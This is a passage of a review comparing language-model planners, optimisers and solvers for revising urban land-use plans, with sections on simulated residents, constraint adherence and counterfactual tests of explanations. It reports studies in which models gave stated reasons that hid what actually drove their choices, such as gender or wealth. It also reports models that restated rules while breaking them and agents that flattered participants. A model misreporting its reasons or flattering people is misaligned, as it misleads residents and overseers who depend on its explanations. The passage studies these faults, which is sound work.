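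### What the discussions changed

Zhou and Jin also removed parts of the procedure to see what each contributed. When residents reported their own opinions without hearing anyone else's, Satisfaction and Inclusion fell by 4.1% to 6.3%. When every resident had the same one-line profile, they fell by 4.7% to 8.0%. The planner working alone did worst on both. Service and Ecology hardly changed. In Huilongguan, Satisfaction rose from 0.738 with one round of discussion to 0.787 with three, and a fourth round added nothing.

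This is some evidence that the plan is adjustable, because the residents' comments influenced it. However, Zhou and colleagues' January report shows that the language model already led the reinforcement learner before any discussion. In Huilongguan, the planner's first draft had a Satisfaction of 0.735, and discussion raised it to 0.784, compared with 0.708 for the reinforcement learner. In Dahongmen, Satisfaction rose from 0.756 to 0.784, compared with 0.576 for the reinforcement learner, so 0.180 of the final lead of 0.208 existed before discussion. Discussion also slightly lowered Ecology in both districts.

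In one revision that Zhou and Jin describe, most residents of the south-western community of Huilongguan were content with the draft, but a few with special needs asked for new facilities on plots 1, 3 and 5. Other residents came to support these requests over the following rounds, and the planner then changed those plots and also plots 8 and 13. Zhou and Jin present this as a minority getting a fair hearing, and perhaps it is. But the woman who backed her neighbours' requests had nothing to gain from them, so some of the support may have arisen because language models tend to agree with whatever they have just read. An adjustable planner also leaves the rest of the plan alone, so it matters whether anyone wanted plots 8 and 13 changed, and none of the four scores would detect a needless change.

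In the January report, the planner turned plot 4 from business into a school because residents with children had often asked for one, and plot 15 also stopped being a business area. That left one community with no shops within reach, and the planner changed plot 12 there from open space to business. Zhou and colleagues interpret this last change as a response to the other two, and they may be right. But the part of the planner's reason that they quote mentions only "the need for more business opportunities and commercial activities within the community". A resident who asked why the open space had gone would not learn from it about plots 4 and 15.

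Zhou and colleagues conclude that their method delivers plans that are "transparent and adaptable". Their evidence for transparency is a few printed exchanges. They neither asked anyone to read the stated reasons nor tested whether those reasons were the real ones.

### The optimiser's own record

Zheng and colleagues tested their reinforcement learner on the same two districts in 2023. It scored 0.710 for Service and 0.730 for Ecology in Huilongguan, and 0.748 and 0.898 in Dahongmen. An evolutionary search scored 0.570 and 0.631 in Huilongguan, and 0.433 and 0.591 in Dahongmen. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table above, because Zheng and colleagues averaged over blocks of housing rather than residents.

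Eight professional planners also did the task, and the reinforcement learner outscored all of them on both measures in both districts, though it had been trained on those measures. In Dahongmen it beat the best of them by 13.6% on Service and 15.4% on Ecology. To compare qualities that are harder to measure, Zheng and colleagues showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans, each with one plan by a human and one by the machine, without saying which was which. Most pairs produced no clear preference, but in two of the Huilongguan pairs the machine's plan won 76 and 85 of the 100 votes. So the designers did not find the optimiser's plans visibly worse, but their votes don't show whether they understood the plans.

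The same study has the best evidence on whether such an optimiser can be adjusted. Zheng and colleagues changed the required numbers and the weight α together. With more facilities and α at 2, the plan scored 0.71 for Service and 0.60 for Ecology. With more parks and α at 0.5, it scored 0.43 and 0.89. A council could therefore get a plan for a greener district by changing a few numbers.

They also tried a way of working in which human designers sketch a concept and the machine fills it in. The designer marks a centre, such as a point around which recreation should cluster, or an axis, such as a line of shops and offices. For a centre, the program adds this term to the reward:

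*r* = (plots within 100 metres of the centre that have the wanted use) / (all plots within 100 metres of the centre)

For an axis, the term averages how far the wanted uses extend along the line and the share of plots beside it that have those uses. After the program retrains, the designer corrects the result by hand. In Dahongmen, plans made this way scored 12.3% higher on Service and 5.0% higher on Ecology than plans designers made without the program. Designers working alone took 50 to 100 minutes per plan, while the trained program took less than a second.

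Zhou and colleagues described earlier tools as "usually hard to adjust", which is therefore too strong a description of this one. Designers adjusted it by drawing on a map, which is arguably a more natural way to show where something should go than writing a sentence. But they could not ask for one change and be sure the rest of the plan would stay the same, because any plot may have a new use after retraining. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how many plots did.

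### Giving an optimiser the residents' needs

An optimiser can aim at Satisfaction directly. Let *x<sub>ik</sub>* be 1 if plot *i* has use *k*, and let *z<sub>mk</sub>* be 1 if resident *m* has use *k* within 500 metres. The task is to maximise

(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (1/|*N<sub>m</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*k* in *N<sub>m</sub>*</sub> *z<sub>mk</sub>*

subject to three rules:

- Each plot has exactly one use, so Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>* = 1.
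- Each use has at least its minimum number of plots, so Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x<sub>ik</sub>* ≥ *s<sub>k</sub>*.
- A resident has a use nearby only if some nearby plot has it, so *z<sub>mk</sub>* ≤ Σ *x<sub>ik</sub>*, where the sum covers the plots within 500 metres of the resident's home.

With 42 plots and eight uses, a plan requires choosing 336 values of *x*. Solvers routinely handle problems of this type, and one could probably find the highest Satisfaction that any plan can reach, or at least a bound on it. That would show how close 0.787 is to the best possible. Zhou and colleagues write that their discussions achieve "a globally optimal outcome", but they computed no such bound.

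No study in this literature seems to have run the solver, but one gave residents' needs to a reinforcement learner. In *LiPUP-MA*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared planners on a Beijing district with 55 plots open to change and a Berlin district with 30. They set the optimisers to maximise the average of Service, Ecology and Satisfaction. They also ran a language-model planner based on Zhou and Jin's design, and their own new system. The study measures Service and Satisfaction using distances along roads, so the levels differ from those in the first table.

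| Planner | Beijing: Satisfaction | Average of three scores | Berlin: Satisfaction | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.430 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.457 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.486 | 0.521 | 0.367 | 0.472 |
| Reinforcement learner | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.394 | 0.478 |
| Language model, Zhou and Jin's design | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.339 | 0.472 |
| Ni and colleagues' system, one cycle | 0.598 | 0.612 | 0.420 | 0.516 |
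| Ni and colleagues' system, three cycles | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.598 | 0.679 |

The advantage that Zhou and Jin reported for their language model disappears once the reinforcement learner is also given information about the needs. The reinforcement learner then matches a language model based on their design in Beijing and beats it in Berlin, where even random changes do slightly better than the language model. Ni and colleagues had to rebuild both rival methods and may not have got the best results from them. Still, this is the fairest available test of the original comparison, and it suggests that the language model's lead came from having information about the needs rather than from planning in language.

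Ni and colleagues' system does far better than either. In each cycle, 300 simulated residents spend a day in the planned district. After every trip, each comments on the place they left, the place they reached and the journey. A language model then picks clusters of plots to revise, gathers the comments, maps and distances for them, and tests changes. In one case, simulated workers had described an industrial estate as easy to reach but cut off from everyday amenities, and the model turned three industrial plots into a park, a recreation area and offices.

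But this planner also receives Service, Ecology and Satisfaction scores from a tool after each trial change, and can undo a change that lowers them. It is a language model doing an optimiser's job, apparently well. The reinforcement learner's score is a poor guide to what optimisers in general can do, because it reached only 0.554 in Beijing on the average it was trained to maximise, when a plan scoring 0.761 existed. The language model's result also shows that generative AI can optimise proposals iteratively in a simulation with fixed plots and three known scores, whereas *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design*, a review by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), found that it "does not yet reliably automate the iterative optimization of proposals".

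Ni and colleagues ran a check that the other comparisons lack. They kept the text of every comment but attached it to a different plot, and when they ran the planner again, the plans got worse. The plans also got worse when the planner received old comments about the original district instead of fresh ones. So the comments and the places they referred to did influence the plan, though this doesn't show that the reason the planner gives for any particular change is the actual reason.

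The results from simulated daily life are less reliable. Simulated residents rated their lives at 2.69 out of 5 under the new system's final Beijing plan and 2.61 under the plan from Zhou and Jin's design. Each figure for the new system comes from a single simulation, because a cycle uses about 60 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Three members of the research group checked whether the ratings of 50 residents fitted their simulated days, and agreed with the language model in 86% of cases. Nobody checked whether the simulated days resembled life in Beijing.

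### Dividing the work

Yong and colleagues' *Intelli-Planner* combines a language model with a reinforcement learner. A user describes the style of district they want, such as a green one. GPT-3.5 uses this description and data on the population and plots to set a target share of land and number of plots for each use. The reinforcement learner then assigns uses to the plots, guided by the language model's recommendations.

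Yong and colleagues tested the system on districts in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, with 34, 52 and 57 plots to plan respectively. The objective score is the sum of four scores, for service, ecology, economy and equity, and has a maximum of 4. For the satisfaction score, language models playing a resident, a developer and a government official rate each plan from "poor" to "excellent". They also tested each half of the system without the other.

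| Version | Beijing: objective | Satisfaction | Chicago: objective | Satisfaction | Madrid: objective | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 2.513 | 0.681 | 3.399 | 0.744 | 3.022 | 0.720 |
| Reinforcement learner only | 2.852 | 0.673 | 3.493 | 0.693 | 3.341 | 0.693 |
| Both | 2.885 | 0.740 | 3.457 | 0.754 | 3.349 | 0.734 |

The combination has the best satisfaction in all three cities and loses little or nothing on the objective score. The study's other results fit less well with the usual view that the optimiser is good at scores and the language model is good at pleasing people. Simulated annealing, an old search method that starts with a plan and keeps making random changes, accepting worse plans less and less often, uses no language and was not asked to improve satisfaction. It still scored higher for satisfaction than a planner that relied on the language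 model for every choice in both Beijing (0.704 to 0.623) and Chicago (0.732 to 0.714). The language model planner was ahead only in Madrid (0.714 to 0.633).

The objective score is also partly circular. The ecology and economy scores measure how close the plan comes to target shares of land, and the language model set those targets. If it set easy targets, every planner would score well.

People can state a preference in words, and the system's optimiser acts on it. Yong and colleagues asked for five styles, from very green to very commercial, and the amount of land given to parks and shops changed accordingly. In one Beijing plan, parks took up 15.6% of the land against a target of 15%. A council could read and dispute these numerical targets. But the reinforcement learner's network partly determines how each plot is used, so a resident who asks about the clinic is no better off than before.

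### Simulated residents and real ones

All these studies measure the satisfaction of simulated residents played by language models. Zhou and colleagues say that they do not know how well such agents imitate people, and that they do not mean to replace real residents. It is unclear whether the scores would be similar if real residents had made the lists.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with real people, though on a different planning question. In an American survey, 843 people had rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale, once for a site an eighth of a mile from home and once for a site two miles away. Support fell 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters when the site was closer. Cai and colleagues put the same questions to eight language models, giving them profiles that covered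 the same combinations of party and housing, in equal numbers. The closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, produced a difference of 0.242. Another produced 0.150, and the other six showed a weak effect, no effect or the opposite effect.

Even the closest model, which got the average right, understated the gap between owners and renters among Republicans and overstated it among independents. Within a typical group, its answers varied about a tenth as much as those of real people. Changing the order of the questions moved its result by 0.367 points, more than the effect it was supposed to reproduce. Cai and colleagues tested fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. But the Beijing experiment simulated its residents with GPT-3.5, which is older than the models they tested.

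The lack of variety among simulated residents matters most for land use. Zhou and Jin's simulated old people want clinics, and their office workers want offices nearby. Zhou and colleagues admit that such needs "might appear to be common sense". If real old people disagree about clinics, as they surely do, a plan that suits the typical old person will score better with simulated residents than with real ones. A language-model planner may be especially good at guessing typical needs, because it learned from much the same kind of text as the models that play the residents. This could partly explain why its draft for Dahongmen did so well before any discussion. However, the random plans also scored well, which suggests that a simple mixture of uses helps a lot too.

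Cai and colleagues also found that asking models for reasons can change their choices. When three of the models had to explain themselves before choosing, between 20.6% and 35.3% of their choices differed from those they made without explaining. Some of this difference is due to chance, since each answer was generated afresh with some randomness, but the result is a reason not to assume that asking for an explanation leaves the decision unchanged.

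Few studies test such systems with real residents, and none compares a language model's plan with an optimiser's. The literature review in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that speak for individual users, repeats a warning that simulated participants risk "creating an illusion of human involvement" while real stakeholders go unheard. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) recruited real people to discuss a planning proposal with two language-model agents, one meant to help them understand it and the other to help them reflect. The proposal was uncontroversial, with average approval of 84% across its various aspects, so the experiment could not show how the agents would perform in a real dispute. Eight participants (4%) commented, unprompted, that the agents tended to agree with them, flatter them or reassure them too much instead of challenging them.

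## Experiments on revising a plan

The scores in the Beijing experiment measure only finished plans, so they could not show whether the planner needed to change five plots when residents had asked about three. A test of adjustability has to compare the plans before and after a request.

### What to count

Requests in ordinary language add a fourth condition to the three that make a plan adjustable, which is that two residents who want the same thing should get the same result, even though they will word it differently. Each condition has a simple measure.

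| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Fulfilment | Requests that the revised plan meets ÷ requests made |
| Stability | Plots outside the request that keep their use ÷ all plots outside the request |
| Validity | Revised plans that meet every constraint ÷ all revised plans |
| Consistency | Groups of reworded requests in which every version gives the same result ÷ all groups |

Stability is hard to interpret by itself, because some requests have unavoidable side effects. In the example with three plots, moving the park to plot A pushes the school onto C, but the clinic can stay on B. If the planner moves the clinic too, it changes one plot more than it has to. The number of needless changes is

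(other plots that changed) − (fewest other plots that any valid plan with the requested change would alter).

In the Beijing revision, two of the 39 other vacant plots changed. If no others did, stability, the share of these plots left unchanged, was 37/39, or 0.95. Although this is high, both changes may have been unnecessary. A solver could find the smallest number of changes needed, but Zhou and Jin did not compute it.

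Many studies replace validity with a gentler figure. Oh, Kim and Oh (2025), in *Flex-TravelPlanner*, a test in which a travel plan has to absorb new requirements, use the constraint pass rate:

Pass rate = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> (constraints that plan *p* meets) / Σ<sub>*p*</sub> (constraints on plan *p*)

Suppose each plan has ten constraints, and each is met 95% of the time, independently of the others. The pass rate per constraint is 0.95, but only about 60% of plans meet all ten. A council that cannot adopt a plan with one school too few needs to know what share of plans meet every constraint.

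A fair test of consistency repeats each wording several times, because a language model's answers vary from run to run even when the wording is identical. A planner can also be consistent but useless if it misunderstands every wording in the same way.

### Language models revising their own plans

No published experiment seems to apply all four measures to a land-use plan. Most of the evidence comes from travel planning where, as in land use, many choices share one set of constraints.

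The most detailed recent test is *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It has 153 conversations, with 570 turns in total, set in 40 Chinese cities. The model receives a traveller's profile, looks up trains, hotels, restaurants and weather with 11 tools, and writes an itinerary timed to the minute. In later turns, the traveller's budget or travelling party may change, or bad weather or a closure may disrupt the plan. Sometimes the model should ask for clarification or report that no plan is possible. A program keeps a hidden list of the requirements in force at each turn and scores the model separately on new requests and earlier requirements. The table shows six of the 18 models.

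| Model | Right kind of response | New request fulfilled | Earlier requirements kept | Explicit requirements met, in plans produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

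Even the best models score only about three quarters on new requests and on earlier requirements. They lose some of the points by giving the wrong kind of response, such as asking a question when the traveller needed a plan. This probably explains most of the result for Qwen3.5 122B, whose plans were reasonable when it produced them. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

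Chen and colleagues looked more closely at Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a traveller's needs kept changing, the model's score for keeping earlier requirements fell to 0.71 by the fourth turn. When outside events disrupted the plan, it gave the right kind of response in 90% of cases, but its score for fulfilling the new request was only 0.60. It did worst when an ambiguous request came on top of several earlier ones, scoring 0.41 for fulfilment.

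Neither score measures stability. A traveller who asks for a cheaper hotel might get one along with entirely different museums, and the revision would still count as a success if the new museums met the stated requirements. This may not matter much for a holiday, but every plot in a town matters to someone, and a needless change can reopen an argument that residents had settled.

Some of these failures have little to do with revising, because a model that cannot satisfy all the constraints at the start will not satisfy them after a revision. In *TREK* (2026), a demanding test in which agents produce a single travel plan, the best of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, gave a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The median agent did so for 6.6%.

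Oh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the same constraints in different orders for 120 trips. GPT-4o kept to the budget in 52% of plans when it received everything at once, 63% when the budget came last, and 47% when the budget came first and a requirement such as a room type followed. Llama also kept to the budget much more often when it came last. So revision can help or hurt, depending on the order in which requirements arrive. An optimiser avoids this problem if it solves the whole model again, because the order of the constraints doesn't affect the best possible score.

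In another 134 tests, the traveller added a preference that the budget was too small to allow, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant several times "if possible". The right response was to keep to the budget and give up the preference. GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 62%. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models favour the most recent request. However, both models also broke the budget in about half of their plans when nothing conflicted with it, so the late preference may explain only a small part of these failures.

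In land-use planning, the minimum number of plots for each use probably plays the same role as a budget. Both apply to the whole plan, while a resident's request usually concerns one place. A model that adds a shop where a resident asked for one may leave the district one clinic short and fail to detect the shortfall.

Asking a model whether it remembers the rules may not prevent this. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models each write research proposals for 38 briefs, with five to eight hard constraints per brief. In some runs, the user then pressed for improvements over several turns, with requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraints. The restatements were almost always correct, but many proposals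 no longer met the constraints.

The share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one depends on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, it ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42% to 99%. Most of the cases that Opus found were stretches rather than clear violations. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each proposal, found a clear violation in 8% of proposals written in one go and in 37% of those written under pressure. The models could still restate constraints that their plans stretched or broke, so a correct restatement is no evidence that a plan obeys them.

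*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models cope well with a growing list of constraints in open-ended tasks, but are considerably less reliable when the user's goal shifts or the task keeps expanding. Conversations about a town rarely just add constraints, and public consultations tend to involve both shifting goals and expanding tasks.

Land-use plans are easier to check than research proposals because a program can check most of their constraints by counting plots and measuring distances. The system by Zhang and colleagues includes such a check, and it replaces a plan with a revised one only if the revision is better. A valid plan always counts as better than an invalid one, and between two valid plans, the one with the higher score counts as better. The system therefore never replaces a valid plan with an invalid one.

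With this procedure and further training, a small language model scored 0.402, 0.459 and 0.451 on small, medium and large land-use problems. The best conventional search method in each size group scored almost the same, at 0.396, 0.456 and 0.451. Three larger models without the special training scored between 0.317 and 0.370. Each revision in these experiments aimed to raise the score and did not respond to anyone's request. The same procedure could serve residents if the program accepted only plans that met their request, satisfied every constraint and changed few other plots. The model might then fail to produce an acceptable plan, but people would know that it had failed.

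### Turning a request into a constraint

A language model can translate the request for a solver instead of revising the plan itself. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, OptiGuide, which Li, Mellou and colleagues built at Microsoft. The paper explains OptiGuide using a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops.

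1. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.
2. OptiGuide sends the question to the language model, together with examples of similar questions and the right code for each.
3. The model writes a line of code that sets the amount shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
4. A checking step looks for faults in the code, and if it finds one, the model tries again.
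5. The solver finds the cheapest plan that meets the old constraints and the new one.
6. The language model turns the solver's output into a reply that gives the new plan and the difference in cost.

The language model never chooses the plan. In the land-use task, a request for a school on plot 19 would become *x*<sub>19,school</sub> = 1, in the notation used earlier for maximising residents' satisfaction. The rest of the procedure would be the same, because the task has the same mathematical form as the coffee problem.

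Li and colleagues tested the translation on five problems, including facility location and staff scheduling. They sorted the questions into groups, most with 10 to 30 questions that differed in names, numbers and wording. A group passed only if every answer was right, which makes this a strict test of both fulfilment and consistency. With no examples to learn from, GPT-4 passed 59% of groups. It passed 93% when given ten examples from the same group, and 84% when given ten from other groups. The drop from 93% to 84% matters for planning because residents will ask for things that no programmer has foreseen.

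Planners at Microsoft used the system to question decisions about where to send new servers. Answering one such question had previously taken more than three operators and an engineer. Two years later, Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues (2025) reported in *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* that the system was around 90% accurate in everyday use but was still limited to the most common questions. They also wrote that language models could not yet reliably build a model of a complex industrial problem from a description.

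That task is much harder than adding one constraint, and results still vary widely. In *EvoOpt-LLM* (2026), a language model trained on 3,000 examples wrote an optimisation model with the right meaning in only 26% of cases. By November, *RobustOPT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 40 correct solutions out of 40 on the first attempt with a version of DeepSeek V4.1. The problems were in robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up well in the worst case, and their descriptions left nothing out, which is true of few planning briefs.

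Jin and colleagues also tested revisions in four cases, including procurement and freight. They changed the costs, asked for more protection against bad outcomes, fixed ten decisions at their earlier values, and then fixed ten more. All 16 results matched the best solutions that a separate calculation found. Nine of the revisions needed no language model because the user could enter the change directly. For the other seven, the system had to write a new version of the program. *ORPilot* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A new price or demand figure needs only another run of the solver, while a new kind of constraint requires a language model to edit a file that describes the optimisation model.

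Re-solving does not by itself keep the rest of the plan intact. The solver looks for the best plan under the new constraints, and that plan may differ from the old one on dozens of plots, even if the gain in score is tiny. However, the solver can treat stability as another constraint. If *u*(*i*) is the present use of plot *i* and there are *N* plots, the rule

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x*<sub>*i*,*u*(*i*)</sub> ≥ *N* − *D*

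allows at most *D* plots to change. By solving the problem for *D* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, planners could find the fewest changes that make the request possible, and what score each further change would buy. Jin and colleagues' procurement case gives an idea of what stability can cost. With everything else equal, fixing the first ten orders raised the worst-case cost by 67.5 million yuan, and fixing another ten raised it by a further 77.7 million.

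A solver can prove that a request is impossible, and *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) also identifies which rules make it impossible. In one example, a student planning a six-semester degree asks why an introductory programming course is not in semester 4, and the system adds a constraint placing it there. The solver then looks for a set of constraints that conflict, but would no longer conflict if any one of them were removed. A compulsory course runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses, both of which run only in spring and require the introductory one. If the student takes the introductory course in semester 4, the next spring is semester 6, which leaves no autumn for the compulsory course. A language model explains this chain of reasons in a paragraph.

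The same method would work in Huilongguan. If residents asked for 11 parks, the conflict would consist of that request, the minimums for the other seven uses, which take up 32 plots, and the limit of 42 vacant plots. Residents could then argue about which minimum to lower. When a request breaks no rule but makes the plan worse, the conflict includes the requirement that the new plan score as well as the best one. Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid most translation errors by having an expert write a template for each type of question, but the system can then answer only the types the expert anticipated.

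### When the translation is wrong

A solver solves the problem as coded, which may not be the one the user described. Li and colleagues saw GPT-4 write code that ran without errors but was completely wrong, for example because it matched the wrong name. They also point out that a request to move a delivery "fifteen days earlier" could mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline. In land use, a model could easily confuse plot 12 with plot 21, or take "near the station" to mean within 300 metres when the resident meant across the street.

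*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes an error of this type in a tool for analysing sales. A tester asked about weeks with "high promotional activity", meaning weeks with high sales, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected weeks with many advertising views. It labelled its choice on the screen and did everything else correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect that it had used a different set of weeks. The model's reading arguably fits the words better than the tester's, which suggests that even a good translator will sometimes miss what a person means.

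Other errors lie in the optimisation model and stay hidden until someone asks for a change. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a buyer needs ten units. Supplier A charges 1 per unit and supplier B charges 2, and in bad conditions B can deliver only four units. If the program leaves out B's limit, its first plan is still correct, because buying everything from A is cheapest. But if the buyer later asks for six units from B, the program allows an order that B may be unable to fill. Similarly, a land-use model might lack the rule that schools stay away from main roads, and its best plan might happen to satisfy the rule anyway. The error would appear only when a resident asked for a school on a main road and got it without a warning.

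In their tests too, one program found the right best value but disagreed with the original problem at 54 of the 205 decisions they checked, and it allowed some decisions that broke a constraint. To compare different checks, Jin and colleagues made one change to each of 256 correct models. In 211 cases, the change affected some decision and the altered model still had a best value. Comparing that value with the known answer caught 136 of these cases, and comparing the two models at many decisions caught 181. In practice, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so only the second check is available. Neither check can detect a rule that is missing from both the original model and the program.

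Automatic checks can also limit what a language model changes. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026), a program checks that each repair to an optimisation model changes only the parts the language model may edit. Another language model checks whether the repaired model fits the problem description. The program's check protects the rest of the optimisation model, but the rest of the plan can still change when the solver runs again.

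A person can catch many of the remaining errors if the system shows its interpretation before it solves the problem. For a land-use request, a fixed template can easily turn *x*<sub>19,school</sub> = 1 back into "school on plot 19" and mark the plot on a map. This description should be generated from the constraint itself, since a language model's paraphrase of the request could repeat the resident's words while the code does something else. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) presents an assistant, tested on a manufacturing system, that needs human approval before it changes anything in the planning model. When a user reported a defective conveyor, the assistant removed it from the list of equipment and found a plan without it. In a small test, the assistant succeeded in all five repetitions for all four solvable cases and three of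 the four unsolvable ones.

### Three routes to the same change

Suppose a district's plan is finished and one of its residents asks for a school on plot 19. The planning office could ask a language-model planner to revise the plan, it could add a constraint and rerun a solver, or it could use a learned policy such as Zheng and colleagues' reinforcement learner.

| | Language-model planner | Solver with an added constraint | Learned policy |
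|---|---|---|---|
| Requested change | Likely, but not certain | Certain if the translation is right and the change is possible | Certain if the program allows only a school on plot 19; otherwise training can only encourage it |
| Rest of the plan | No guarantee | Guaranteed up to a chosen number of changes, if the model has such a rule | No guarantee for plots the policy still chooses |
| Constraints | No guarantee without a separate check | Guaranteed for every constraint in the model | Guaranteed only where the program blocks or discards invalid plans |
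| Other wording | May give another plan | May give another constraint; the same constraint gives the same best score | Does not matter once a programmer has set the change |
| Main cost | Calls to the model, and checking the result | Building the model, then anything from seconds to hours per run | Training, which took about two days per district; almost nothing for a change the policy can already handle |

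The solver gives by far the strongest guarantees, but they apply only once someone has built a good model of the district. They are also weaker when the problem is too large to solve fully, as in the largest Toronto neighbourhoods.

How easily a learned policy can revise a plan depends on the request. Forcing a use on one plot, such as number 19, needs no retraining. If the policy visits the plots in a fixed order and always takes the most probable use, plots before number 19 would keep their uses, while later ones might change because the network's input has changed. Adding a new goal is harder. The network in Yong and colleagues' system receives each plot's geography, its surroundings and totals for the district, but not the target for parks, which affects the network through the reward during training. If the council raises that target, the network needs retraining unless the language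 model's recommendations are enough to shift its choices.

Policies also perform worse when reused in new districts. Zhang and colleagues trained three types of network on 1,512 land-use problems and tested them on 378 others. The networks scored between 0.184 and 0.289, well below conventional search methods, which need no training and scored between 0.391 and 0.456. Zheng and colleagues' planner did far better against the methods it was compared with, but they trained it separately for each district.

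The logistics results should apply fairly well to land-use requests that name a place and a use, because each can be translated into a single constraint for the solver. The travel results are a weaker guide, because an itinerary depends on thousands of facts about trains and opening hours that a land-use model does not need, while one change to a land-use plan can affect the distances for hundreds of homes. Residents also make less specific requests, such as asking for a street to feel livelier. A language-model planner can propose something at once, and the resident can say whether it is what they meant, but no experiment has measured how many attempts this takes or how much of the plan stays the same afterwards.

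## Testing explanations by changing what the model is told

A planner may do everything residents ask and give a sensible reason for every plot, yet those reasons may have had nothing to do with its choices. Researchers can check this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one feature of the input, run the model again, and see whether its choice changes. They then check whether the explanation had named that feature. According to *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), faithful explanations should more often mention features that change an answer than features that do not.

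### Taking away the stated reason

Suppose the prompt for the district with three plots includes the sentence "Older residents live near plot A". A language model plans the district 20 times, and in 18 of those runs it puts the park on A and gives the older residents as the reason. We then delete the sentence and run the model another 20 times. If the park still goes on A in 17 runs, there is no sign that the older residents affected the choice. If it goes there in only 6, they almost certainly did.

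Repeating the runs lets us estimate how often chance alone would produce a given gap. If the sentence made no difference, a gap as large as 18 against 6 would arise about once in 4,000 such comparisons. A gap of 18 against 17 could easily be chance, but it does not prove that the sentence had no effect, because with so few runs a true drop of about 25 percentage points could also produce it.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this idea into a score. They first measure how much each feature of a question affects the model's answers:

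Effect = average over *v* of Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y* | *v*) ln[*P*(*y* | *v*) / *P*(*y* | original)]

Here *v* ranges over the feature's other possible values, and *y* over the possible answers, which in the example are "park on A" and "park elsewhere". A fall from 18 to 17 gives an effect of 0.85 ln(0.85/0.90) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.10), or about 0.01. A fall from 18 to 6 gives 1.03. The second measure is how often the model's explanations name the feature. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across the features of a question, so a model scores well if it usually names the features that influenced its answer and seldom names others.

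In one example from Matton and colleagues, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, each with a short description. It preferred the woman in 74 of 100 runs, usually citing skills or age and never gender. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs, and again never mentioned gender. Someone who read only the explanations would have had no reason to suspect that gender affected the choice.

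Matton and colleagues scored explanations from three models on 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 about medical cases. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the social bias questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and 0.30, and GPT-4o 0.56 and 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. The margins of error are wide (0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o on social bias), so the ranking means little. Individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell, and explained that what the two men were doing was ambiguous. But the men's actions had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, while their wealth, which the explanations never mentioned, had an effect of 0.64. When wealth was removed from the question, the model often chose the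 man who had asked for help with the measurements. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught it not to choose when a question mentions social identity, which is a reasonable ground for not answering but does not appear in its explanations.

The same method can test influences that nobody would think to put in an explanation. If the park moves from A to C when the prompt lists the plots in reverse order, then the order of the list affected the plan, and a reader could not have learned this from a note about older residents.

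### When either of two reasons is enough

There is another possible explanation for the 17 out of 20. A park on A would also serve more households than one on B or C, and perhaps the model puts the park on A if either older residents live there or the household figures favour it. To find out, we have to change both facts, separately and together. The counts might look like this.

| | Household figures favour A | Household figures are the same for every plot |
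|---|---|---|
| Sentence about older residents included | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Sentence deleted | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Changing either fact alone shows no effect. But the right-hand column shows that, without helpful household figures, the presence of older residents raises the count from 6 to 17. The model's explanation therefore named a real influence but was incomplete. A resident might wrongly conclude from it that the park would go elsewhere if the older people moved away.

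If changing one feature doesn't change the model's output, that is weak evidence that an explanation citing the feature is false. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a prompt with ten relevant facts has 10 single deletions, 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Researchers usually test single features and accept that they will miss some influences.

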